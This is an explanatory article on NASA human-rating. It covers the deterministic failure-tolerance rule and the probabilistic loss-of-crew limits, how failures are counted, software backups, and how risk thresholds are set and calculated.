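# Failure-tolerance rules and loss-of-crew probabilities in NASA human-rating

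## What human-rating is and the two kinds of safety requirement in it

Human-rating is the process by which NASA certifies that a space system may carry people on defined missions. It applies to spacecraft, their launch vehicles, planetary bases, surface vehicles with life support, and spacesuits. Many of NASA's requirements for a crewed vehicle would also make sense for an expensive satellite, since both have to work. Human-rating adds requirements because the people have to come back even if the mission fails.

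NASA certifies crewed spacecraft against two kinds of safety requirement. A design either meets or breaks a deterministic rule, whatever the estimated probability of failure. The central example is that a crewed spacecraft must survive at least one failure without a catastrophe. A probabilistic requirement limits the calculated probability of losing the crew on a mission, for example to 1 in 270.

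Both kinds of requirement are also used outside spaceflight. A fire code that requires two staircases in every hotel is deterministic, and an inspector can check compliance by counting staircases. A requirement that a city's river wall overflow no more than once a century, on average, is probabilistic. Checking it requires estimating how often the wall will overflow, using flood records and a model of the river.

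The two kinds of requirement cover slightly different events. NASA's technical standard for human-rating (NASA, 2023) defines a catastrophic event as the death or permanent disability of a crew member or passenger, or the unplanned loss of a major element of the crewed system that could cause either. Permanent disability means, roughly, an injury or illness in which someone loses a limb, an eye or the use of a vital organ and which ends their career. Because of the clause about major elements, an accident can be catastrophic even if everyone survives.

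Failure tolerance is the ability to keep a needed capability after a stated number of failures. If a capsule has two flight computers and either can bring it home, its flight computing tolerates one failure. An abort is the forced early return of the crew to Earth in the spacecraft that would normally have landed them. NASA distinguishes this from escape, in which the crew leaves that spacecraft, as a pilot leaves a plane in an ejection seat.

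Loss of crew, or LOC, is the death or permanent disability of one or more people aboard, and engineers express its likelihood as a probability per mission. They calculate this probability by probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a model that combines the probabilities of the individual failures in each sequence that leads to an accident. NASA compares the result with two levels of safety. The safety threshold is the minimum level it will tolerate for a given mission, and the safety goal is a higher, long-term target for missions it flies repeatedly.

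### The documents

NASA's human-rating requirements are in four main documents, and the mission determines which of them apply. The oldest is *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), usually called NPR 8705.2C. It sets out the certification process for crewed systems that NASA develops for its own missions, and NASA can extend it to other systems by separate agreement. The International Space Station and the Russian Soyuz spacecraft are exempt because both programmes already had their own procedures.

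The certificate covers the whole crewed system, meaning everything the crew occupies and everything physically attached to it while they are aboard. A rocket carrying a crewed capsule is part of the system during the climb to orbit. A propulsion module that launches without crew and later docks with the crewed spacecraft is also part of the system, but the rocket that launched the module is not.

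Until 2023 the third chapter of the same directive also contained the technical requirements. According to a 2011 NASA presentation, *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, their number fell from about 59 in 2003 to 51 in 2005 and 32 in 2008, as NASA prescribed fewer features and expected more analysis from each programme. In December 2023 NASA moved the chapter into a separate standard, NASA-STD-8719.29, because an internal rule bars technical requirements from directives of this type. NASA changed nothing of substance in the move, and put off many of its own experts' comments to a future revision that would take account of its Moon and Mars plans and its commercial partnerships.

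NASA has a separate document, HEOMD-003, for crewed missions beyond low Earth orbit. Its Revision B, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), collects the requirements, standards and process for deep-space programmes that the 2017 directive does not cover. NASA based the document's approach on that directive, which still applies to the Orion capsule, the Space Launch System rocket that launches it and their ground systems. On a Moon landing, astronauts would therefore leave Earth in vehicles certified under the directive and could descend to the surface in a lander certified under HEOMD-003.

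The fourth document, NASA's *ISS Crew Transportation and Services Requirements Document* (CCT-REQ-1130, 2017), covers company-run flights to the space station. Bayt and Lueders describe it in the abstract as containing every technical, safety and crew-health requirement that is mandatory for certifying such a service. NASA avoids the word "human-rating" here. Spaceflight Now reported in December 2010 that the agency preferred "ISS crew transportation system certification" because it ties the approval to a specific mission. NASA kept both kinds of safety requirement under the new name. The 39-page set of requirements it had drawn up by then included failure tolerance, an abort capability during ascent, and limits on the probability of a fatal accident.

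Most of this was still current in December 2026. NASA's 8000 series list of safety and quality standards that month showed the 2023 standard in its first version with no changes, so the promised revision had not appeared. A May 2026 copy of NASA's list of directives gives the 2017 directive an expiry date of 10 July 2025 and shows no successor. However, NASA still cited the directive as applicable in August 2025, and its public overview of human-rating still listed it in September 2026. For deep-space missions, the latest revision appears to be Revision B, from May 2024. For the commercial crew document, the latest public version that is easy to find is Revision F, signed in September 2017, though NASA may have revised it since.

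### Who decides

The programme manager is responsible for meeting the requirements and passes them on to companies through specifications, contract clauses and statements of work. For deep-space systems, the manager and the Technical Authorities first decide which requirements apply to the mission, given how much risk NASA's leadership has agreed to accept. The manager then leads reviews as the design matures. Bayt divides certification into four functions: confirming that the requirements are the right ones, verifying that the system meets them, drawing on experience from earlier flights and accidents, and accepting the remaining risk to the crew.

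A Technical Authority is an official who oversees a programme without depending on it for funding, and whose authority is delegated from the NASA Administrator, the head of the agency. Engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine each have a separate line of Technical Authorities. They are independent so that someone with no schedule or budget to protect must agree before the programme takes on certain risks.

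The medical line is the clearest example of how this works in practice. NASA (2025) described it in an interim directive that ran from August 2025 to August 2026. The agency's chief health and medical officer delegated authority to the chief medical officer at Johnson Space Center in Houston, who delegated it to health officers assigned to individual programmes. A programme's health officer could grant relief from a requirement only if doing so did not increase the risk. Requests that raised the risk went to the agency's chief health and medical officer, as did requests with high consequences for crew survival, life support or the ability to abort. That officer also had to concur before NASA granted a human-rating certificate.

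NASA also asks the director of Johnson Space Center, where astronauts are based, to agree on the crew's behalf to risks the crew will bear. Under the 2023 standard, the director and the Technical Authorities must concur before a programme can leave certain hazards without failure tolerance. The deep-space document requires similar agreement for waivers, which are documented permissions not to meet a requirement that still applies. The associate administrator who runs NASA's exploration systems directorate must endorse each waiver and is accountable for the risk. If the waiver concerns the certification process or the core technical requirements, four more people must concur: the chief of safety and mission assurance, the chief engineer, the chief health and medical officer and the Johnson director, or their delegates.

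The documents differ on who grants the human-rating certificate. Under the 2017 directive and the 2023 standard, the Administrator grants it for Orion, the Space Launch System and their ground systems. Under the 2024 document, the NASA Associate Administrator grants it for the other crewed deep-space systems, such as a Moon lander, at the request of the head of the exploration systems directorate. (The NASA Associate Administrator is a single official who serves the whole agency and is senior to the associate administrators who head its directorates.) In both cases, NASA's general safety policy requires the directorate head to define the acceptable level of risk to the crew and the Administrator to approve it.

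Human-rating certifies a design for a class of missions, which NASA calls reference missions. Before every flight, NASA separately certifies that the actual vehicle is ready to fly and that its builders and operators have stayed within the certified design. For deep-space systems, NASA also checks before each crewed mission whether anything has changed enough to fall outside the certificate. It repeats the human-rating only after a substantial change, or if construction, testing or flight exposes a gap in the earlier work.

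### When the rule and the number disagree

A design can meet the failure-tolerance rule without meeting the loss-of-crew probability requirement, and vice versa. Consider a hypothetical spacecraft whose crew's survival depends on 100 separate functions. The designers give each function two strings, each a complete chain of equipment that can perform the function alone. Each string fails on 1 mission in 100, independently of the others. The spacecraft loses a given function only if both its strings fail, which has a probability of 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10,000. Every function tolerates one failure, so the design satisfies the rule.

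But the crew dies if any one of the 100 functions goes, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^100 ≈ 1/100.

This design's risk is far above the ceiling of 1 in 270. If the designers removed all the backups and built each remaining string to fail only once in 100,000 missions, the total risk would fall to about 1 in 1,000. That is well below the ceiling, but the design would then break the failure-tolerance rule in 100 places.

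If the figures are right, the second spacecraft is the better one and the rule is an obstacle to choosing it. But nobody can confirm the "1 in 100,000" by flying the vehicle 100,000 times. Engineers have to estimate it from component tests, experience with similar hardware and a good deal of judgement. If the estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the total rises to about 1 in 100, and the crew has no backup either. The rule needs no such estimate, but it treats a part that fails constantly the same way as one that almost never fails, and it does not add up the hazards.

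NASA's engineers have long argued about failure tolerance, and *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, a presentation, identifies it as the most debated requirement. Opinions range from replacing it with a reliability target to requiring designs to survive two failures everywhere. NASA's position in 2011 was that "some level of prescription remains appropriate", because it could not validate designs driven by reliability analysis alone. The presentation also concludes that engineers should weigh failure tolerance together with reliability predictions and the mission's objectives.

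Under the 2023 standard, a space system must still meet probabilistic criteria "with a specified degree of certainty" and also tolerate failures. NASA adds that calculated values such as LOC rest on assumptions and are not enough on their own to establish that a system is safe. A programme must therefore present other information with the number, including a list of the hazards that contribute most to it, the failure tolerance against those hazards, supporting evidence from ground and flight tests, and specific reasons for any dynamic phase of flight in which the crew has no backup or abort. NASA also warns that redundancy alone does not meet the intent of the failure-tolerance rule.

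The 1996 safety standard of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), *Space Product Assurance*, more plainly puts the deterministic approach first. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations. Under its standard, safety policy consists of a deterministic programme "supported by probabilistic risk assessment". Engineers first identify the hazards and rank them by the severity of their consequences. They eliminate the hazards they can, minimise the others and add controls. They then apply probabilistic assessment only to the remaining risks, to show compliance with safety targets, compare designs, rank the largest contributors and inform decisions such as whether to approve a waiver. For an individual hazard, they consider probability only where reducing the severity of its consequences is not enough, for instance where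 they must rely on the reliability of a safety device.

NASA's 2023 standard sets no such order of precedence, and both requirements are mandatory.

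## What the failure-tolerance rule demands and how failures are counted

NASA currently requires a crewed spacecraft to survive at least one failure without a catastrophic event. It required the space shuttle and the International Space Station to tolerate two failures, and from 2003 to 2008 its agency-wide directive set the same minimum for new crewed vehicles. That minimum dropped to one in 2008, though the space station still has its own stricter rule.

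The rule requires a spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure. Under NASA's 2023 standard, a programme must use its design work and safety analysis together to decide where the spacecraft should survive two or more failures, and whether each backup should be a copy of the primary equipment or something that works differently. A capsule could comply while tolerating two failures in its flight computers but only one in its cooling system.

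### From two failures to one

NASA has parallel rules for equipment failures, human errors and software malfunctions, and it relaxed all three between 2003 and 2008. The table summarizes the successive versions that *NASA's Human Rating Requirements* compares.

| Year | Equipment failures | Operator errors | Flight software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Survive two in systems essential to crew safety; where that is impractical, survive one | No rule listed | No rule listed |
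| 2003 | Survive any two | Survive two errors of any kind, or one error and one failure | Provide redundant, independently developed software to steer in dynamic phases such as ascent and entry |
| 2005 | Survive any two | Survive two inadvertent actions, or one such action and one failure | Prevent or limit common-cause failures in time-critical software |
| 2008 | Survive at least one; analysis sets the level | Survive at least one inadvertent action | Be able to limit hazardous behaviour by critical software |

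The 1998 text let designers plan for one failure instead of two wherever two was impractical, and the 2003 directive removed that option. In 2005 NASA kept two failures as the starting point but let programmes argue for exceptions, for instance where another backup would no longer reduce the risk. The 2008 revision made one failure the starting point. Programmes now add backups where analysis shows they are needed, and they still have to justify the level of failure tolerance they choose. NASA made the change partly because its Constellation Moon programme was struggling with the weight of the extra equipment.

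The 2023 standard repeats the 2008 rule for equipment almost word for word. Bayt's 2024 document for deep-space missions sets the same minimum. It also requires each programme to write guidance on interpreting the rule and to make that guidance binding in its contracts.

### The space station's stricter rule

The two-failure rule still applies on the International Space Station. Under NASA's *ISS Safety Requirements Document* (2019), no combination of two failures, two operator errors, or one of each may cause a disabling or fatal injury, or destroy the station, a crew-carrying vehicle or a major ground facility. To comply, equipment suppliers must show either three separate controls against each such hazard or an accepted design for minimum risk.

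Two controls are enough for less severe hazards, which NASA calls critical. These include the loss of an uncrewed cargo ship. The loss of a crew vehicle counts as catastrophic even if nobody is aboard.

These requirements apply to everything that anyone launches to the station, operates there or stores there, so a visiting spacecraft's cargo must meet the two-failure rule. The 2019 document alone does not establish that every system in the spacecraft itself needs two backups. For requirements specific to Boeing's CST-100 capsule and several other vehicles, it refers suppliers to a separate set of interface requirements, SSP 50808, which NASA's *Crew Transportation Operations Standards* names as part of the basis for certifying commercial crew flights.

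### Counting failures

To apply a rule that a system must survive one failure, someone has to decide what counts as one failure. If a power supply that feeds four computers burns out and all four stop, a designer could count one failure or five.

*Failure-Tolerant Avionics for Crewed Space Systems* (Hodson, Loveless and colleagues, 2024) sets out NASA's recommended way of counting failures in a spacecraft's avionics, meaning its computers, data networks and connections to sensors and controls. Hodson and colleagues wrote the guidance because they saw a "disconcerting trend" of designers misreading the requirement. Some designers reused an uncrewed vehicle's backup scheme without checking that it was adequate for a crewed one. Others considered equipment that stops working but not equipment that does the wrong thing.

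To count failures, engineers start from the event they want to prevent, such as a collision that kills the crew while a capsule is docking. They list the functions that help prevent it, such as controlling the direction in which the capsule points. For each function, they consider what would happen if it were lost or worked incorrectly, for example by firing a thruster at the wrong moment. They record the worst result and how quickly it would follow. In an example from Hodson and colleagues, faulty pointing control during docking leads to a collision in under a minute.

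At this stage the engineers ignore how likely each failure is and give no credit for backups. They also consider functions in combination, because losing two minor functions together can be far worse than losing either alone. For example, operators have nearly lost vehicles after losing communication and navigation at the same time.

The engineers then map each function onto the hardware that performs it, remove one piece of hardware, and ask whether what remains can still prevent the event. Each piece they remove is a fault containment region, which is a group of components that a single fault could disable because they share something, such as a power supply or a clock signal. The engineers count any number of component failures inside one region as one failure. To survive *f* failures, a spacecraft must spread its critical functions across at least *f* + 1 regions.

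A hypothetical capsule has four flight computers, any one of which can bring it home. If each computer has its own power supply and shares nothing with the others, the capsule has four regions and survives three failures. If two computers run from one supply and two from another, it has two regions and survives one failure. If all four run from the same supply, it has one region and survives no failures.

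The *f* + 1 formula gives a minimum, which may not be enough when failed equipment produces wrong output instead of none. If two computers disagree, there may be no way to tell which is right, but a third allows a majority vote. Hodson and colleagues describe a lander with three altimeters, each of which reports through its own interface unit to three flight computers. The computers first make sure that they all hold the same three readings, then use the middle one. If the altimeters report 100, 102 and 5,000 metres, the computers use 102. A single faulty altimeter can't move the middle value outside the range of the two healthy readings, whatever number it reports.

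Another solution is to pair two computers that compare their results and send nothing when they disagree. Such a pair is very unlikely to issue a wrong command, but it stops sending commands if either computer fails, so it is more likely than a single computer to stop working altogether. Even if every subsystem in a spacecraft tolerates a failure, the spacecraft as a whole may not, because of how the subsystems depend on each other.

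Designers cannot assume that failures occur one at a time or that equipment fails harmlessly. Effects of the normal environment do not count toward the number of failures a spacecraft must tolerate. For example, radiation in space regularly causes momentary upsets in electronics, and a spacecraft that has already lost a computer must still withstand one.

With NASA's agreement, however, designers may leave out some kinds of failure, either by proving that they are harmless or by arguing that the risk, given their probability and consequences, is small enough. The second option brings probability back into a rule that is supposed to work without it. Hodson and colleagues put two limits on these exclusions. With rare exceptions, an excluded failure still counts in the reliability calculation. NASA may also require the spacecraft to tolerate a failure that could quickly cause a catastrophe,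 however improbable the designers think it is.

A spacecraft that satisfies the failure-tolerance rule may still need more backups to meet its reliability target, according to the same paper.

### What counts as a backup

NASA does not let emergency equipment count towards failure tolerance. The 2023 standard excludes fire extinguishers, emergency breathing masks, launch and entry pressure suits, and systems used only for launch aborts. Such equipment responds to an emergency that has already begun, and it may not be enough, as when a fire grows too large for an extinguisher to put out.

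The exclusion covers launch abort systems, even though they can save everyone aboard, because NASA's definition of a catastrophic event includes the life-threatening loss of a major part of the vehicle. A rocket explosion beneath a capsule therefore counts even if the capsule has already pulled the crew clear. The failure-tolerance rule is meant to prevent the explosion, while separate abort requirements address how the crew would survive one. The 2003 directive also expressly allowed designers to credit emergency systems with reducing the probability of a death.

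Ending a mission early counts as tolerating a failure, as long as the crew comes home using the normal equipment and procedures. Suppose a capsule in low Earth orbit has only one unit for removing carbon dioxide from the cabin. If that unit fails, the air becomes dangerous after ten hours, but the crew can make a normal landing within six, so the capsule tolerates the failure without a second unit. The same capsule would not tolerate the failure two days from Earth on the way back from the Moon. Whether an early return is enough depends on what engineers call the time to effect, the interval between a failure and the harm it causes.

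The 2023 standard is inconsistent about pressure suits. In its explanation of the main rule, NASA gives suits worn during re-entry as an example of a backup that protects against loss of cabin pressure. The next requirement lists the same suits among the emergency equipment that does not count as a backup. A designer who relied on the example could end up with no recognised backup for cabin pressure. In the deep-space document, Bayt keeps the exclusion but leaves out the example.

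### Backups that fail together

A backup is useful only if the failure that disables the primary leaves it working. NASA calls an identical backup similar redundancy. It protects well against a part that wears out or has a manufacturing flaw, because the backup probably does not have the same flaw at the same moment. But it offers little protection when the primary fails under conditions that nobody anticipated, because the backup meets the same conditions and has the same weakness.

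NASA addresses that problem with dissimilar redundancy, and its main example is the Russian Soyuz capsule. A Soyuz normally steers during re-entry, but if it loses its primary attitude control, it can make a ballistic entry, following an unguided path to the ground. It also carries a backup parachute.

Soyuz TMA-1 switched to ballistic entry in 2003 while bringing the station's Expedition 6 crew home, and it landed 400 kilometres short. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* lists the cause as an undefined yaw value, a missing number for the direction in which the capsule was turned. The backup worked, but the capsule could not give the recovery teams an accurate location, and the crew had to fend for themselves until help arrived. The Soyuz later received a location system as a result.

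Even a dissimilar backup can share a weakness with the primary. NASA's example is a spacecraft whose backups all work differently but draw their power through one conduit, so anything that cuts the conduit disables them all. Hodson and colleagues name four things to look for: shared software, shared hardware designs or manufacturing methods, shared physical space, and shared outside resources such as power. For example, a fire could burn two computers in the same compartment even if they have separate power supplies.

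Hodson and colleagues write that some common causes of failure usually remain in practice, and that how many are acceptable depends on how much risk the programme is willing to take. NASA warns that adding backups can make the whole spacecraft less safe, because they increase complexity, mass and power demand. The programme and its Technical Authorities therefore have to agree on which failures to consider and where a dissimilar backup is practical. Two spacecraft could both qualify as tolerant of one failure while differing greatly in how many shared weaknesses they contain.

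### Operator errors

The 2003 directive counted human errors much like equipment failures. It required that no two human errors, and no combination of one human error and one equipment failure, could kill or permanently disable anyone. Human errors included omissions, such as forgetting to close a valve, as well as wrong actions.

NASA's Crew Office objected when the agency revised the directive. According to *NASA's Human Rating Requirements*, the office considered some of the space station's protections against human error "over-bearing" and of little benefit to safety. It argued that inadvertent actions were the main problem, and that guarding against every other kind of error made the system more complicated and so created new opportunities for error. NASA narrowed the rule to two inadvertent actions in 2005, then lowered the minimum to one in 2008, leaving analysis to determine any higher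 level.

The operators covered by the rule include anyone who commands the spacecraft during the mission, whether an astronaut or a flight controller in Houston. Ground commands have often caused damage. In one incident that Prokop collected, an erroneous command in 1982 cut off contact with the Viking 1 spacecraft and ended its mission.

The 2023 standard keeps part of the old two-event rule by requiring a spacecraft to tolerate an inadvertent action while any single system failure is present. It does not require the spacecraft to survive two equipment failures. The crew is more likely to make a mistake when equipment has failed, because they are busier and working with unfamiliar procedures.

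The deep-space document also sets an order for dealing with human error. Designers first try to prevent errors, then make them less likely and easier to detect and correct, and then limit the harm they cause.

### Software and the shuttle's fifth computer

Identical backups are weakest against software faults. Every copy of a program contains the same flaw, and computers that receive the same data at the same time will reach it together. Voting then gives no protection, because all the computers can produce the same wrong answer.

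The space shuttle's designers worried that one software error could make four of its computers fail, so NASA added a fifth, with independently developed code, for ascent and re-entry. The crew could choose between the main software and the backup. The 2003 directive required the same approach for all human-rated spacecraft, at least for steering during phases such as ascent and entry.

NASA was then planning the Orbital Space Plane, a crew vehicle that would launch on existing commercial rockets, which had no backup flight software. The programme argued that other methods could be just as reliable, and in 2005 NASA changed the rule to accept three: independent software on an identical computer; a separate guidance platform with its own computer and software; or nearly the same source code compiled separately for different types of processor. The last method came from the Boeing 777 airliner.

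NASA then studied the question across the agency for the Constellation programme. Engineers decided against a backup program for the Ares rocket because the flight was short and the code was small and simple, so the remaining risk did not justify the cost. They recommended one for the Orion capsule, running on different hardware, to cover ascent, re-entry and other critical manoeuvres. It would do only enough to get the crew through the emergency while the main software recovered. They also planned manual controls that would let the crew breathe, communicate and manage essential power without a computer. The 2008 directive allowed both decisions because it required only a way to limit dangerous software behaviour.

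How software fails matters a great deal to this choice. Prokop, NASA's technical fellow for software, analysed 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023 that two NASA teams had gathered over two years. Spacecraft accounted for 31, and most of the rest involved rockets and aircraft. In 47 incidents, or 85%, the software kept running and produced wrong or unexpected output. In the other eight, it stopped or went silent.

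The difference matters because silence is much easier to detect. A simple timer can detect that a computer has stopped responding and switch to another. Wrong output can look normal until the spacecraft acts on it, and an identical backup will probably produce the same output. Restarting seldom helps either. Prokop judged that it would have solved the problem in three of the eight silent failures and only one of the other 47, the 1991 failure of a Patriot missile battery whose rounding error grew the longer the system ran.

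Prokop also sorted the incidents by what was wrong:

| Finding | Incidents | Share of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault originated in the code or its logic | 32 | 58% |
| Fault originated in stored data or settings | 9 | 16% |
| Fault originated in unexpected sensor input | 8 | 15% |
| Fault originated in a command or operator input | 6 | 11% |
| Extra code could have prevented the incident | 22 | 40% |
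| Conventional programming or computer-science error | 10 | 18% |
| Nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem | 9 | 16% |

The first four rows add up to all 55 incidents. The last three are separate judgements, and an incident can fall under more than one of them or none.

The 40% that involved missing code poses the biggest problem for anyone designing a backup. In 2007 a group of F-22 fighters crossed the International Date Line on their first overseas deployment, and their computer systems crashed because the software could not handle the crossing. If no requirement mentioned the date line, testing the code against its requirements would not have revealed the problem, and a second team working from the same requirements could easily have left out the same thing.

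A 1990 experiment by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, cited by Prokop, supports this worry. Separate programs written from the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Using different programming languages made little difference. None of Prokop's 55 incidents came from a compiler, a programming language or an operating system. This counts against the third method NASA accepted in 2005, compiling the same source code for different processors. That method guards against faults in the compiler or the processor, but both versions still contain any errors and omissions in the source. Prokop concludes that an effective backup needs its own requirements and tests.

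The percentages are uncertain because many of the classifications are matters of judgement, as Prokop acknowledges, and because the teams collected only incidents that caused harm, disruption or a close call. A computer that crashed and restarted without consequence would probably not appear, so the sample probably understates how often software goes silent and how often a reboot works. The study also did not establish which of the vehicles had backups, or whether a different backup would have saved them. It does show that wrong output has repeatedly caused serious accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

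NASA's guidance now covers wrong output. *HR-31*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, applies the one-failure rule to both software and hardware. A spacecraft complies if it can control the hazard while every copy of the software is failing, for example with a dissimilar backup or direct manual control. Manual control must be independent of the faulty software, because a pilot's override that runs through part of the same program may fail along with the automation.

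A spacecraft can also comply by repairing the software before the failure does harm, even if it has no backup. NASA's first example is a reboot. Given Prokop's findings, a programme that relies on this option should have to show that restarting would clear wrong output as well as a crash. Recovery is also impossible during some phases of flight, which NASA calls blackout zones, because a catastrophe would follow too quickly.

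The documents differ on what a programme must do about a blackout zone it cannot eliminate. The handbook treats the zone as non-compliance and requires a formal variance tied to the specific hazard. Bayt's deep-space document lets the programme seek an exemption instead. The failure-tolerance rule itself provides for this exemption, so a spacecraft that receives one can still comply with the rule.

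## How loss-of-crew targets are set, calculated and checked

A spacecraft can satisfy the failure-tolerance rule and still be more dangerous than NASA will accept, so NASA also caps the total risk to the crew. Programmes have to show by calculation that the risk is under the cap, because nobody can fly a new spacecraft often enough to measure a risk as small as 1 in 270.

### Thresholds and goals

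NASA began setting agency-wide caps after it relaxed the failure-tolerance rule in 2008, because programmes now needed a way to know when they had done enough. Groen (2011), in *Current Issues of the Safety Goal and Safety Threshold Policy*, traces the caps to the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which oversees safety at NASA. In 2009 the panel praised the more flexible rule but warned that it was "viable only if a common understanding of 'sufficiently safe' exists". Otherwise each programme or company could settle on a different standard. The panel asked NASA to state the acceptable levels of risk itself, with confidence intervals, for each category of flight.

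In a related complaint in 2006, the panel said that NASA's discussion of risk before a recent shuttle launch had concentrated on two of the 569 hazards then thought capable of causing a catastrophe, and that nobody had assessed the overall likelihood of a catastrophe. If each of the 569 hazards had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing the crew, the combined chance would be about 1 in 176.

NASA responded with a safety threshold and a safety goal. It uses the threshold to decide whether to acquire a system. A programme that meets the threshold but not the goal can fly, but it must keep working on safety upgrades until it reaches the goal. According to *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014), NASA allows this because a newly flown design is typically too risky to accept in the long term, and programmes can reduce the risk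 considerably as they learn from flights. NASA does not say how quickly a programme must move from the threshold to the goal.

Besides meeting the loss-of-crew threshold, a programme has a duty to make the system "as safe as reasonably practicable", according to Dezfuli and colleagues, several of whom worked for NASA or its contractors. It should make a further improvement unless the money, time or lost performance involved would be out of proportion to the gain in safety. A capsule with a calculated risk of 1 in 400 would meet a threshold of 1 in 270, but its designers would still have to fix a problem if the fix was cheap.

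### Requirements, estimates and the flight record

Some loss-of-crew figures are limits, some are calculations and one is a count of accidents. People often quote them side by side, so the table separates them by type.

| Type of figure | What it covers | Date | Loss of crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Commercial flight to the space station, 210 days | 2010 | 1 in 270 |
| Requirement | The same flight, without credit for safety checks made at the station | 2015 and 2017 | 1 in 200 |
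| Requirement | Launch and re-entry on that flight, combined | 2015 and 2017 | 1 in 500 |
| Requirement | First two Artemis landings, lunar operations only | Reported 2026 | 1 in 40 |
| Requirement | First two Artemis landings, launch to splashdown | Reported 2026 | 1 in 30 |
| Later estimate | Apollo Moon missions | Reported 2026 | 1 in 10 |
| Later estimate | Shuttle flight at the end of the programme | 2011 | About 1 in 90 |
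| Flight record | Two losses in 135 shuttle flights | 1981–2011 | About 1 in 70 |

The Artemis and Apollo figures come from Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*, an account of the inspector general's March 2026 report. Subtracting the Artemis limit for lunar operations from the limit for the whole mission leaves about 1 in 120 for everything else, including launch from Earth and the return. NASA is prepared to accept more than twice the risk that shuttle crews actually ran. Each threshold applies to a particular kind of mission, and landing near the Moon's south pole is much harder than a trip to low Earth orbit.

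The two shuttle figures differ because the record covers all 135 flights, including the early ones, while the estimate of 1 in 90 describes the vehicle after decades of repairs and redesign. The Apollo figure is harder to check. No Apollo crew died in space, but if the risk had been 1 in 10, the chance of making seven landing attempts without losing anyone would still have been about 48%, so the record is compatible with that estimate and with much lower risks.

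NASA has two overall loss-of-crew limits for commercial flights, 1 in 200 and 1 in 270. In March 2015, NASA changed the loss-of-crew requirement to measure how well the spacecraft's own design withstood orbital debris, a main contributor to the risk. A company could no longer count protection that the station provided, such as inspections of the heat shield while the spacecraft was docked. The limit without that protection was 1 in 200. Since 1 in 270 was still cited for the whole mission, the company probably had to reach 1 in 200 by design, and the station's inspections were supposed to make up the difference.

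### The limits for launch and re-entry

Published accounts disagree about how much of the commercial crew risk NASA allowed during launch and re-entry. Boing Boing (2011) reproduced part of an *Air & Space* interview in which NASA's Ed Mango gave limits of 1 in 500 for ascent, 1 in 500 for entry and 1 in 270 for the whole mission. These limits are inconsistent, because two risks of 1 in 500 add up to 1 in 250. A spacecraft that only just met the ascent and entry limits would exceed the mission limit even without the risk from its 210 days in orbit.

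NASA's own requirements are consistent. Clark (2010) reported in *'Human-rating' document hits the Web with new name* that the December 2010 version limited loss-of-crew risk to 1 in 1,000 each for launch and re-entry, or 1 in 500 together. Everett and Dezfuli likewise give 1 in 1,000 for ascent. By 2015 NASA had a single limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry combined, which it kept in the 2017 revision. Mango's version appears to apply the combined limit to each phase by mistake. The mistake is easy to make from wording like that in Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment*, which gives 1 in 500 for "launch and reentry" without saying whether that means both together.

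A combined limit of 1 in 500 for ascent and entry is consistent with the overall limit of 1 in 270, leaving about 1 in 590 for the rest of the mission. It is also closer to what NASA (2010) promised when it introduced the 2010 requirements, a system roughly ten times safer than the shuttle for ascent plus entry. Both shuttle losses happened in those phases, so the shuttle's record there is 2 in 135. A limit of 1 in 500 would be about seven times better, whereas separate limits of 1 in 500 for each phase would total 1 in 250, less than four times better.

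Replacing the separate limits with a combined one allowed companies to offset weaker protection during entry with a safer ascent, which Mango said in the same interview that NASA did not want. If a company could show a risk of 1 in 10,000 for ascent, it could accept about 1 in 526 for entry and still comply, whereas the 2010 requirements would have held entry to 1 in 1,000. NASA still requires companies to calculate the two phases separately, so its reviewers can see such an imbalance, but it uses only the total to decide whether the design passes.

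### A small risk assessment

To calculate a loss-of-crew probability, engineers first list initiating events, the faults or outside events that could begin an accident. For each one they draw an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever something could still save the crew. Each path through the tree is a sequence of events with its own probability.

Consider a hypothetical capsule that has to fire its main engine to leave orbit. The engine fails to start on 1 mission in 50. If it does, the crew can use the backup thrusters, which fail 1 time in 20. If they fail too, the crew has a day's worth of air in which to get the engine working, and half the time they manage it. Three of the paths through this tree end with the crew safe: the engine starts, the thrusters work, or the repair succeeds. The crew dies only on the remaining path, and its probability is

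1/50 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 1/2,000.

The engineers repeat this for the other initiating events and add up the fatal sequences. For this capsule, suppose there are only four:

| Initiating event | Chance per mission | What else must go wrong | Chance of losing the crew | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main engine does not start | 1 in 50 | Thrusters fail (1 in 20) and repair fails (1 in 2) | 1 in 2,000 | 25% |
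| Cabin leaks | 1 in 100 | Crew cannot seal it (1 in 10) or land in time (3 in 10) | 1 in 3,333 | 15% |
| Heat shield is damaged | 1 in 500 | Damage burns through during re-entry (1 in 2) | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| Main parachute fails | 1 in 200 | Reserve parachute fails (1 in 25) | 1 in 5,000 | 10% |
| All four | | | 1 in 500 | 100% |

Damage to the heat shield is the rarest of the four initiating events, but it accounts for half the loss-of-crew risk because the capsule has no backup for the shield. Engine failure, which is ten times as frequent, accounts for a quarter of the risk.

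Engineers might estimate the thrusters' figure of 1 in 20 by adding the probabilities of a stuck valve (1 in 50), a faulty controller (1 in 50) and a loss of power (1 in 100). They can use flight records for equipment that has flown many times, but otherwise have to rely on tests, similar hardware and judgement. Multiplying the probabilities along a path assumes that the model accounts for anything that could cause two of the failures together. If a single fault could disable both the engine and the thrusters, the true risk would be higher than 1 in 2,000.

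Some inputs are assumptions that everyone agrees to use. In the commercial crew requirements, the calculation covers the time from when the crew boards before launch until they leave the spacecraft after landing. It includes the possibility that a fault leaves the spacecraft unable to bring its crew home from the station, so the crew needs rescuing. NASA had not finished its rescue plans, so it told analysts to assume a 97% to 99% chance that a rescue would work and to multiply that by the chance of a successful re-entry.

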